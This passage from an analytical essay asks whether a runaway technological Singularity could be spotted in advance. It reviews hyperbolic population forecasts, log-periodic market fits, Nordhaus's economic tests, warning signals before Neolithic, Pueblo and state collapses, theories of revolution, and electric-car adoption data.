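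In the model above, however, this measured value equals 1 + (d*g*/d*t*)/*g*², so it exceeds 1 whenever the growth rate is rising, whatever the cause. At the start of the *p* = 0.9 history, it is 1.4. To avoid a false alarm, the analyst has to work out how much of the acceleration comes from adding researchers and subtract that part.

An observer can also wrongly rule out a runaway. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) analyses a case in which research also uses capital built from savings. If technology improves in proportion to *A*^*p* *K*^*q*, where *K* is now the stock of capital, a runaway requires only that *p* + *q* exceed 1, even with a constant population. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, someone who measured only *p*, the effect of existing knowledge on research, would wrongly conclude that growth could not run away.

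### A doomsday that has passed

The best-known date from a hyperbolic curve is Friday, 13 November 2026, which comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Crowding slows the growth of most populations, because their members compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the paper suggested that a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural limits. Its growth rate would then rise with its size.

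They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best curve was almost exactly hyperbolic, with a typical error of 7 per cent, and it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. They picked 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

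The economist Michael Kremer later gave the loop a more explicit mechanism, which Sandberg summarises, as do Johansen and Sornette. Better technology feeds more people, and more people produce more inventions. If income per head stays at subsistence, population grows in proportion to its square, which gives a hyperbola. Kremer found that for most of history the percentage growth rate of population had indeed been roughly proportional to population.

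The formula implies around 50 billion people in 2023, when the actual number was 8.06 billion, but it had failed long before then. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the formula predicted total population well until the 1990s. For 1999 it gives about 6.8 billion, against an actual 6 billion. Yet the annual growth rate had peaked in 1970, at 2.1 per cent by Johansen and Sornette's figures. Between 1987 and 1999 the population grew by 1.5 per cent a year, half of what the formula required. Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen that hyperbolic growth was ending a decade or more before it was obvious in the total.

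Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about 10 years. These errors are about 24, 26, 14 and 15 per cent of the time then remaining, so the forecast improved mainly because the date was closer.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) casts doubt on the earlier predictions. Yakovenko plotted 1/*N*, where *N* is world population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. In data from 10,000 BCE onward, he found such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. Extended forward, it reaches zero in 2030. Growth was close to exponential before 3000 BCE, then accelerated gently until 1700 along a curve with a singularity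 in the year 3130.

A forecaster in 1690 with Yakovenko's data would have expected the singularity more than 1,400 years later. Around 1693 the speed of population growth roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the projected date became eleven centuries earlier. Smooth acceleration is therefore a poor guide to when a singularity will occur if a new source of growth can arrive partway through.

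After 2000 the plotted line bends away from zero. Yakovenko fits this with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then falls, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His peak is probably too low and too early. If the population keeps growing by roughly 70 million a year, it will pass 8.23 billion by about 2026. An error in the peak would not affect his finding that hyperbolic growth has ended.

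In his explanation, the hyperbolic phase ended because the characteristic time of growth had shrunk to the length of a human life. People need decades to grow up and have children, so the population could not keep accelerating. Machines don't have this limit, and Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if mental capital could be copied, as it could be with AI. The end of hyperbolic population growth is therefore only weak evidence against runaway growth in which software does the research.

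Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite and meant that something would bring growth under control first. The 1960 article supports this interpretation, since it calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimates that this would mean families of just over two children. Read this way, the curve was a sound warning that the trend had to stop before about 2030. It did not indicate whether catastrophe, policy or parents' preferences would stop the trend, and its date was more than fifty years after the turning point in growth.

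### Oscillations that speed up

Johansen and Sornette extended the method to world output and to stock indices, including two centuries of American share prices. They concluded that population and the economy were heading for the same singularity, in 2052 give or take ten years, and that it would mark an abrupt change to a new regime.

Plain hyperbola-like curves did not determine the critical date precisely. Johansen and Sornette report that many different solutions fitted almost equally well. Their direct fits gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones index. To narrow the range, they also looked for oscillations that get faster as the critical date approaches. These are called log-periodic because they are regular in the logarithm of the time left. In the population data, each oscillation was about 2.8 times shorter than the one before.

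Such a pattern would be a useful precursor because observers could use it to estimate the critical date independently of the growth curve. Suppose peaks occur 280, 100 and 36 years before the critical date. An observer who sees only the peaks measures gaps of 180 and 64 years, a ratio of about 2.8. Dividing the last gap by 1.8, the ratio minus one, gives about 36 years from the last peak to the critical date.

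Adding the oscillation cut the error of the population fit to about a quarter of its previous size. But the full formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series was short. When Johansen and Sornette removed a few points and refitted the formula, the results stayed much the same except when the series stopped in 1970, which is all the data a forecaster in 1970 would have had. They also acknowledge that population figures for past centuries come from statistical models rather than counts, and such models can make growth look smoother or more regular than it was.

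For the Dow they fitted a more elaborate version. They discarded most of the fits because the values were implausible, and chose among the remaining five partly by how well each agreed with earlier work on crashes. The best fit implied that the index, then near 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised treating the later part of the extrapolation with great caution. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was still far short of 100,000 in 2026. The index did rise, but it didn't accelerate as the curve required. Going from the curve's value of about 38,000 in 2019 to 100,000 in 2026 would have taken growth of about 14 per cent a year.

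The method's main support comes from financial bubbles. Johansen and Sornette list log-periodic patterns before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the Nasdaq crash of April 2000 and several others, and in 21 bubbles in Latin American and Asian markets. But researchers chose these price rises because they had ended in a crash or a severe correction, so the list gives no false alarm rate, and inferring from it that the pattern predicts a crash risks the prosecutor's fallacy.

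According to Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Sornette later set up a Financial Crisis Observatory, which checks 25,000 assets every day for these patterns. Daily monitoring avoids hindsight bias, but it makes the false alarm rate crucial. If the test wrongly flagged one asset in a thousand, it would produce 25 false alarms a day.

Runchey defends the approach as testable. A forecaster who fits the curve commits in advance to a range of dates, a strength of acceleration and a frequency of oscillation, and if those dates pass with no change of regime, the forecast was wrong. He wants AI forecasters to make similar commitments, although he thinks there are still too few data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate the curve's seven parameters.

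That is a good standard, but Johansen and Sornette don't meet it. By 2001 population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They argued that friction and the finite size of any real system round off a singularity, so the slowdown was a sign that humanity had already entered the transition. If speeding up and slowing down both count as confirmation, population data can't test the theory before 2052. Their prediction about share prices was easier to prove wrong and has done badly.

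Other researchers have looked for accelerating patterns in history itself. Nottale, Chaline and Grou listed 14 economic crises of Western civilisation, from the Neolithic to 1975, and found that the intervals between them shrink toward a critical date of 2080, give or take 30 years. Sandberg warns that such lists suffer from biased memory. Recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, and it is easy to pick events that fit the pattern. One sign of this bias is that the intervals shrink toward the date when someone compiled the list. If people remember one great turning point from the past decade, one from the decades before and one from the centuries before that, history will seem to be nearing a climax whenever they make the list.

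### Jumps between steady growth rates

Hanson used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, as Johansen and Sornette had, but found that a few exponential growth modes fitted two million years of output better than a hyperbola did. According to Sandberg's summary, the hunting, farming and industrial modes had doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each switch made growth more than a hundred times faster, in less time than the old economy took to double.

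These two readings of the same data lead to opposite expectations about early warning. If growth follows a hyperbola, its rate rises for centuries before the singularity, and that rise is the warning. In Hanson's version the rate is constant before each jump, so a long period of steady growth is no evidence against a coming jump. He suggested that if each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next switch would fall somewhere in this century, an estimate based on two past transitions. The industrial mode in his fit also has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, several times faster than any yet observed worldwide.

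A simple calculation shows how short the run-up could be. Suppose total output is the sum of an old sector and a new one that grows 144 times as fast, the ratio between Hanson's farming and industrial modes. (His preferred fit combines the modes in a more complicated way.) The total growth rate has doubled by the time the new sector reaches 0.7 per cent of output. The new sector then needs about seven more doublings to make up half the economy, which takes 45 years at 6.3 years per doubling. If the next mode were faster again by the same factor, it would double every 16 days, and those seven doublings would take less than four months.

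Someone who tracked the new sector itself could get more warning. The sector would need about 20 doublings to grow from one millionth of the economy to half of it, which takes around ten and a half months at 16 days per doubling. But they would have to know which of many tiny, fast-growing sectors to follow, and most such sectors slow down while they are still small.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

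The economist William Nordhaus looked for conditions that runaway growth would require, rather than fitting a curve to the past. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defined a Singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In the model with *p* = 1.5, growth passes that level after 60 years, nine years before the model reaches infinity.

He reasoned that fast progress in computing needn't speed up the whole economy, because production also uses labour, energy and materials. Whether it does depends on how easily firms can replace those inputs with computers and software, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use 1.25 per cent more capital for each worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital.

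When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, scarce labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering. When it is above 1, capital accounts for a growing share of production. Because people can use output to build more capital, and that capital keeps improving, growth accelerates without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even as labour's share of income falls toward zero.

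He derived six indicators from this model and checked them against American data.

| Indicator | Expected before a Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
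| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Rising, with intellectual property growing most | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if official figures miss gains in computing | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

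Nordhaus also checked whether consumers might accelerate growth by shifting their spending toward goods that technology makes rapidly cheaper. Data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929 showed that spending instead shifted slightly toward sectors with slow progress, which lowered economic growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

His conclusion that the Singularity was not near was reasonable as far as it concerned an economy-wide acceleration already under way in 2014. His estimates of a century or more deserve less weight, because he extended recent trends at their current pace, and in a runaway the pace itself increases. In the model with *p* = 1.5, growth rises from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent in the first ten years. A straight line through those two points reaches 20 per cent after another 370 years, whereas the model reaches it in 50.

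A runaway may not even require passing the elasticity test. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms accumulate data that make their machines more productive. Output in the model reaches infinity in finite time, even though capital and labour are not easy substitutes overall and each additional piece of data can be worth much less than the last. This happens because enough data eventually let machines replace people within individual tasks, and that substitution comes to dominate. A measured elasticity below 1 today would therefore not rule out a later runaway.

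Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. The summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of that version, also lists slowing wage growth and the slow fall in the price of capital other than computers as evidence against an early Singularity. One participant agreed that the tests point that way but objected that they rest on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The same person thought that periods of acceleration and periods of stagnation both tend to persist, and that the recent stagnant decades should push back forecasts based on long-run growth by at least 20 to 40 years.

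The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has turned the six indicators into an ongoing scoreboard, with fixed rules for deciding whether each one shows evidence of takeoff and how strong that evidence is. The lab adds that even if all the indicators fit an AI-driven takeoff, they would not prove that one was coming.

Productivity growth is now the most disputed indicator. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and has entered a "harvest phase", in which years of investment in a new technology finally produce returns. If so, one of Nordhaus's clearest negative results has begun to reverse.

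*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, offers an explanation that doesn't require new technology. Output was growing at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while growth in labour input had slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Firms shedding surplus hours after a downturn would produce this pattern. They can shed those hours only once, so the boost to productivity growth should fade within a few years, whereas runaway technological growth would make productivity growth keep rising. One year of strong productivity growth isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

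### A loop that has not started

Sandberg doubts that historical data can settle whether an intelligence explosion will occur. That doubt applies to all of these methods, since the feedback loop behind such an explosion may not have started yet.

A model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, described by Sandberg, illustrates the difficulty. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years while only people work on improving it. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, spending on machines adds researchers, and the doubling time shrinks in proportion as the combined workforce grows. In the model, computing power per dollar becomes infinite about 5 to 21 years after machines match people, depending on how much is spent on AI.

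Before that milestone, machines add almost nothing to the research workforce, and computing improves at its usual exponential pace. All of the acceleration comes afterwards. Two thousand years of population and output data ending the day before would show no trace of it, and an economist applying Nordhaus's tests to those data could correctly find nothing unusual.

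## What the record of social upheavals shows

If a Singularity were a shift between two stable regimes, its closest precedents would be cases in which societies abandoned one way of life for another. Researchers have looked for critical slowing down before population collapses, migrations and market crashes. They have also looked for a rising risk of collapse as states age. Theories of revolution explain why some upheavals surprise even their participants.

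### Neolithic farmers

After farming reached Europe, populations in many regions grew quickly, then became unstable and collapsed. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, tested whether these populations recovered more slowly from setbacks before collapsing. Without censuses, they estimated population from radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave more bone, charcoal and seeds to date, so adding up the probabilities of all the dates from a region gives a rough curve of its population over time. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse.

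A radiocarbon date is a range of years, so each sample contributes to many neighbouring points on the curve. This makes neighbouring values similar regardless of how quickly the population recovered. The record also gets denser as the population grows, and a change in density can create a false signal. Downey and colleagues simulated sampling biases, dating errors and the gradual loss of older material, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result.

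The simulations don't remove selection bias, because all nine datasets lead up to a collapse. The nine regions also aren't independent tests, because their dates depend on the same calibration and neighbouring regions had similar weather.

The timing of the signals would also have made them hard to use. IFLScience reports that the population of the Paris Basin grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and collapsed about 6,225 years ago. It dates the warning signs to about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the collapse.

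### Pueblo builders

A much finer record comes from the south-western United States, where Pueblo farmers built with timber. Tree rings show the exact year many of the beams were cut. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used yearly counts of felled trees over eight centuries. Construction came in bursts, and each ended in a slump during which people left their communities and changed their buildings and pottery.

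Scheffer and colleagues reasoned that people who had lost confidence in their society would build differently. They illustrated this with a model in which each person is either content or wants change, and tends to adopt the attitude of others:

*A*ₜ = tanh(*P* + *cA*ₜ₋₁ + noise)

*A* is the average attitude, from −1 (everyone is content) to +1 (everyone wants change). *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is the pressure to conform, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. Near an equilibrium, the autocorrelation from one year to the next is *c*(1 − *A*²).

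Suppose *c* is 1.5. When 5 per cent of people want change, *A* is −0.9 and the autocorrelation is 0.29. The autocorrelation rises to 0.77 when 15 per cent want change, and reaches 1 at 21 per cent. A slight further rise in *P* then raises the share who want change to about 96 per cent. They are still a minority when the society tips, but anyone who could measure attitudes every year would see them recover more and more slowly from disturbances beforehand.

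Scheffer and colleagues removed the trend from the data for each burst of construction, ended the analysis before the slump and calculated both indicators in a moving window, usually of 60 years. They compared each indicator's trend with those in 1,000 randomised series containing the same cycles. The table gives the probability that such a series would show a trend at least as strong by chance.

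| Period | Years analysed (AD) | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketmaker III | 501–684 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Pueblo I | 705–871 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| Pueblo II | 873–1118 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Early Pueblo III | 1157–1215 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Late Pueblo III | 1217–1283 | 0.613 | 0.101 |

Only two of the five autocorrelation trends are significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the combined p-value for all five is 0.0038. The result held when the researchers changed the window and the smoothing. Testing the trends against randomised series was sensible, because Gamot (2026) shows that the simpler Mann-Kendall trend test would routinely give false warnings of transitions.

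Drought alone doesn't explain the slumps. The researchers also reconstructed how much of the region was suitable for growing maize each year, and found many bad spells that weren't followed by a slump. Other archaeological evidence points to rising violence towards the end of three of the periods, and in some cases to growing inequality.

Growth in the counts themselves could also explain the result, since the analysis covers phases when construction was increasing. Suppose tree-cutting always varies by 30 per cent around its trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and archaeologists recover a random sample of the beams. With an average of 10 beams a year, the counts have a standard deviation of 4.4 and an autocorrelation of 0.24. With 40 beams a year, the figures are 13.6 and 0.39. Both indicators rise although the society is as resilient as before, because chance matters less in a larger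 sample. The test can't rule this out, because the randomised series have no such growth in their fluctuations.

The researchers also chose the date of each slump by eye. The autocorrelation stayed at roughly 0.4 or less, whereas in theory it should approach 1 at the threshold. Random gaps in the surviving wood would lower it, so the low values don't refute their interpretation, but nobody could have used them to judge how near a transition was.

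The largest upheaval in the record had no clear warning signal. In the late 1200s, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the exodus to outside causes, including a severe climatic downturn and pressure from other groups. Their explanation is plausible, but the last period was so short that they had to use a 20-year window, which could easily miss a real signal.

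### Whether states become frailer with age

Historical records rarely have annual data of this quality, but many include the dates when a state began and ended. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used such dates to ask whether premodern states became more likely to end as they got older. They used two databases, one with 324 states and the other, Seshat, with 291.

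Scheffer and colleagues concluded that a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. In the data, the most common lifetime is about 200 years. If the yearly risk were a constant *λ*, the share of states that survived to age *t* would be e^(−*λt*), and short lifetimes would be the most common. By contrast, a person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

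A simpler explanation may be that the record misses short-lived states. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state that lasted only a few years might leave too few traces for archaeologists to find. Historians may also treat it as an uprising or an interlude, as they do with England's eleven years as a republic. Seshat mostly samples history once a century, so it can miss states that rise and fall between sampling dates.

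Wand assumed a constant risk *λ* and a chance of being recorded that rises with a state's lifetime as 1 − e^(−*μt*). Multiplying the two gives a curve of recorded lifetimes proportional to

e^(−*λt*) − e^(−(*λ*+*μ*)*t*)

For example, suppose *λ* and *μ* are both 0.35 per cent a year. A state that lasts 50 years then has a 16 per cent chance of being recorded, and one that lasts 200 years has a 50 per cent chance. The most common recorded lifetime is 198 years. The apparent risk rises from zero and levels off, even though the real risk is constant.

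Wand found that this curve fits the two databases almost as well as the model of rising risk. For the 324 states, the data are only about 1.7 times as likely under rising risk as under constant risk with missing records. A ratio that small is very weak evidence for the ageing theory, though Wand doesn't claim to have refuted it. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, gives another reason for doubt. In some countries the risk was high just after a polity formed, then fell, and rose again later.

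These data also include events, such as changes of dynasty, that are poor precedents for a Singularity. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes that a "termination" can be anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, describes a stricter version of the dataset that counts only the loss of independence for more than 25 years.

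Even if states do age, their age gives little warning. A 200-year-old state would be in more danger than a 20-year-old one, but past 200 years the estimated risk is roughly constant, so a state's age no longer helps predict when it will end.

### Markets that react to their own signals

Financial markets have long daily records and frequent crashes, so slowing down should be easier to detect in them than in other social systems. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European share indices and found rising variability before crashes but no slowing down. They suggested that shocks had grown stronger while the market's stability stayed the same, which would make the crashes noise-induced transitions.

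Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, tested four crises and found evidence of slowing down before the crash of October 1987. Their results were mixed or insignificant for the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, in *Are Critical Slowing Down Indicators Useful to Detect Financial Crises?*, found mixed results for the 2008 crisis in ten European exchanges and the United States, which depended on the series they used.

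Researchers also disagree about whether rising variability or calm is the warning sign. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all had recognisable precursors, including accelerating growth and assets that increasingly moved together, but that volatility was often stable or falling beforehand. The log-periodic forecasts of bubbles rest on a similar view.

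Traders may be part of the reason. Suppose a share has fallen 10 per cent below what it is worth and closes a twentieth of the gap each day. Anyone who notices can buy today and expect to gain about half a per cent tomorrow, an enormous return for one day. Once people recognised the slow recovery, they would buy until most of the gap had closed, and the pattern would disappear from the data.

An alarm that reliably predicted market crashes in old data could stop working once people acted on it. If it usually sounded a month before a large fall, investors would sell on the day it sounded and bring the fall forward. Banks might also reduce their lending in time to prevent the crash, which would make the alarm look false.

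Variability is harder for traders to remove. Traders who know that prices will swing widely still don't know whether to buy or sell, so trading on that knowledge need not make the swings smaller. This would fit the combination that Guttal and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that traders caused it.

Share prices could be an unreliable warning of a Singularity. If investors came to trust some pattern in the shares of AI companies as a sign of a takeoff, their trades would change the pattern. Quantities that nobody can trade, such as how long courts take to clear cases, don't have this problem, but governments and companies could still react to them.

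### Why revolutions surprise people

In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran explained such surprises in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and applied the explanation to the fall of communism in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who dislike a government often pretend to support it, because they could lose their jobs or their freedom for opposing it openly. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Protesting becomes less dangerous as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join.

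Nobody can see these thresholds, because each person knows only their own discontent and may believe that they are almost alone in it. Kuran cites a survey taken after the East German revolution in which 76 per cent of East Germans said it had completely surprised them and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

The table compares two societies of ten people that differ in one person's threshold. Nobody protests initially in either society, because nobody is willing to go first.

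| | Thresholds | Protesters at first | Protesters after one person's threshold falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Society B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone becomes willing to protest alone after the police beat their brother. In Society A, the other person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. In Society B, everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so the first protester stays alone.

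Before the beating, the streets were equally empty in both societies, so no statistic of public behaviour could have distinguished them. Even a perfect secret survey would help little if it reported only the average threshold, which is 4.6 in Society A and 4.7 in Society B. A forecaster would need to know everyone's threshold and who was about to change their mind.

Kuran's argument is also a reason to be wary of explaining revolutions in hindsight. Once a government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say that they always opposed it, and its real opponents can finally speak. Evidence of earlier discontent becomes plentiful, and the revolution looks inevitable. A historian who collects warning signs from memoirs and interviews will therefore find more than anyone could have found at the time.

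But some revolutions can be detected even when people hide their preferences. The model of Pueblo attitudes also includes strong pressure to conform, yet it still produces slowing down. In that model, small shifts in attitude happen all the time and can influence some visible activity that no government polices, such as cutting trees. In Kuran's account, fear hides opinions until someone acts. An analyst would do best to look for traces of discontent that people can safely leave, such as savings moved abroad or applications to emigrate.

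Small protests could also give early warning, if people dare to hold them. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) note in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* that the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model has the same structure as a physical model of a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When one fibre breaks, the others take on its load, and some may break too. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the bundle fails all at once, with no smaller breaks beforehand. If their strengths vary moderately, the breaks come in larger and larger bursts before the bundle fails. If they vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there may be no single breaking point.

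If people's thresholds for joining a protest vary moderately, each failed protest might be larger than the last, and this growth would be a warning. A government that suppresses even tiny protests deprives itself and everyone else of this evidence.

### A quarter of the group

Researchers can create a small society and try to tip it, although they can't measure the thresholds of a whole country. Damon Centola and colleagues did this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of members saw a photograph of a face, suggested names for it, and earned money if their names matched. Each group soon settled on one name.

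The experimenters then added people who had secretly agreed to use a different name whatever the others did. These committed minorities made up roughly 15 to 35 per cent of the group. The old name survived unless the minority reached about 25 per cent, at which point most of the group switched to the new one. In a group of 24, that share is six people, and Centola and colleagues report a case in which one person made the difference between failure and success.

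Counting only converts would have given little warning. Minorities just below the threshold won over few of the others, so their results did not show that one more activist could convert nearly everyone. The size of the minority was a much better sign, but to use it, an observer would have to know who was committed and where the threshold was. Real activists can hide their commitment or exaggerate their numbers.

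The experiment doesn't show whether a group slows down as it nears the threshold, because each minority stayed the same size throughout. The 25 per cent threshold also isn't a general law. In the game, switching names cost players only a few missed payments, and nobody was strongly attached to the old name. Krueger and colleagues note that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends on factors such as who interacts with whom.

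### The dispute over social tipping points

Some researchers think that writers now use "tipping point" for almost any large social change. Krueger and colleagues report this criticism and add their own complaint that people often use the various terms for sudden change loosely and interchangeably. The definitions they cite also conflict, since one allows gradual change while another requires feedback, a threshold and a lasting result. A market crash from which prices recover within months would not meet the second definition because its result doesn't last.

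Calling a change a tipping point suggests that it has a threshold and that the usual warning signals should precede it. An election result or a fashion can change quickly without either. If analysts call every fast change a tipping point and then look for slowing down beforehand, they should expect to fail often, and those failures will be weak evidence about the theory.

Such thresholds are hard to identify, as the first social use of the term "tipping point" shows. In American cities between the 1940s and the 1970s, white residents left many neighbourhoods once the share of black residents passed some level. According to Krueger and colleagues, early researchers concluded that there was no universal or predictable level. Later work with better statistics found thresholds, but these differed between cities and were associated with racial attitudes, which changed over time. Between 1970 and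 2010, access to housing elsewhere became more important than attitudes. A threshold estimated from one decade's data could therefore mislead forecasters in the next.

Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, describe a broader objection, that tipping points are so hard to observe outside theory that the concept has no practical use. They reply that scientists have identified some tipping points, with varying certainty. For instance, many fish die when a litre of coastal water contains less than 2 millilitres of dissolved oxygen, and observations support a shift from forest to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year.

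This is a good defence of the general concept, but the examples are all physical or ecological. Rocha and colleagues give no comparable figure for a revolution or a change in social norms. They also argue that when several forces act together, as they do in any society, many different combinations of conditions can mark the threshold. A level of inequality that was safe in one decade might then be dangerous in the next if food prices or trust in the courts had changed. Some societies probably do tip, as the defenders claim, but the critics are right that nobody can yet say where the threshold lies in a particular one.

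### Signals found in advance

The best evidence of slowing down comes from farming societies whose troubles built up over decades or centuries, though it has other possible explanations. Results for market crashes are inconsistent. For revolutions against feared governments, there is a good theoretical reason to expect no public signal.

In every historical case here, researchers already knew the outcome when they began looking for warning signs. None of these studies gave advance warning of a social transition. The closest to a success is the program that learned from one year's r/place game and then detected transitions in the next game.

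Ecologists have come closer to testing warning indicators before the outcome is known. Krueger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added nutrients to a lake and set limits for the indicators in advance. When the indicators crossed those limits, the researchers stopped adding nutrients, and the developing bloom of toxic-type bacteria reversed. They were studying a single lake, and they knew the cause of the bloom and could remove it. To run a similar test on a society, analysts would have to publish their limits before the outcome was known, and people might read the forecast and change what they did.

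## Warning signals in the adoption of technology

Technology markets leave much better records than farming villages or revolutions do, because companies log their customers' activity every day. A dominant product can also be a stable regime that a newer product displaces, so evidence from these markets bears mainly on a Singularity understood as a shift between two stable regimes. Adoption curves also matter to anyone who treats acceleration as a sign of runaway growth, because growth that is about to level off can look the same.

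### Five spikes in attention

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) carried out the most direct test so far in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*. They used data from Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-sales website, to calculate the daily share of advert views that went to battery-electric cars from the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94 per cent of the adverts were for used cars. They treated the dominance of petrol and diesel as the stable state and looked for signs that it was weakening.

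The electric share was small but growing, and five times it jumped at least three standard deviations above its smoothed trend. The first two followed announcements in 2020 that the government would ban new petrol cars, initially from 2035 and then from 2030. The third came in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying of fuel. The last two came in March and June 2022, when fuel prices rose sharply.

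After each spike, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen 75 per cent of the way back to its earlier level. This return time grew with each spike after the second, and after the last spike it was more than six times as long as after the second. Their employer, the University of Exeter, described a change from a few days to as much as several weeks.

But the causes of the spikes also lasted for different lengths of time. A ban that takes effect in ten or fifteen years is news for a day or two, while high fuel prices cost drivers money every time they fill up. Boulton and colleagues argue that they control for such differences by measuring each return relative to its own spike. This corrects for the size of a shock but not for its duration. Suppose interest halves every day once its cause has gone, so that it takes two days to fall by 75 per cent. If the cause persists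 at full strength for ten days, the return takes twelve days, six times as long, even though people lose interest at the same rate once the cause has gone.

The journal published the two referees' comments and Boulton and colleagues' replies. One referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on the basis of four episodes of slowing. He also asked whether other rises in petrol prices had had no effect. Boulton and colleagues agreed that some had none, and suggested that media coverage as petrol approached £2 a litre explained the difference. The other referee, Lennart Baumgärtner, noted that five return times without error bars could not establish a significant trend. Boulton and colleagues agreed and softened their claims.

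### Rising variance and autocorrelation

Boulton and colleagues also tested the standard signals, autocorrelation and variance. They subtracted a smoothed trend from the electric share and computed both signals in a two-year moving window. Both rose, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76 for autocorrelation (p = 0.016) and 0.89 for variance (p < 0.001). They still rose when the researchers changed the window and the smoothing.

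Baumgärtner objected that a single spike affects every two-year window that contains it. Five and a half years of data contain fewer than three separate windows, so a few spikes can shape the whole trend. Boulton and colleagues had tested significance by shuffling the data 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data showed a stronger trend. Baumgärtner doubted this test because shuffling removes all resemblance between one day and the next. Boulton and colleagues replied that this was the purpose, since it shows what trends could arise by chance.

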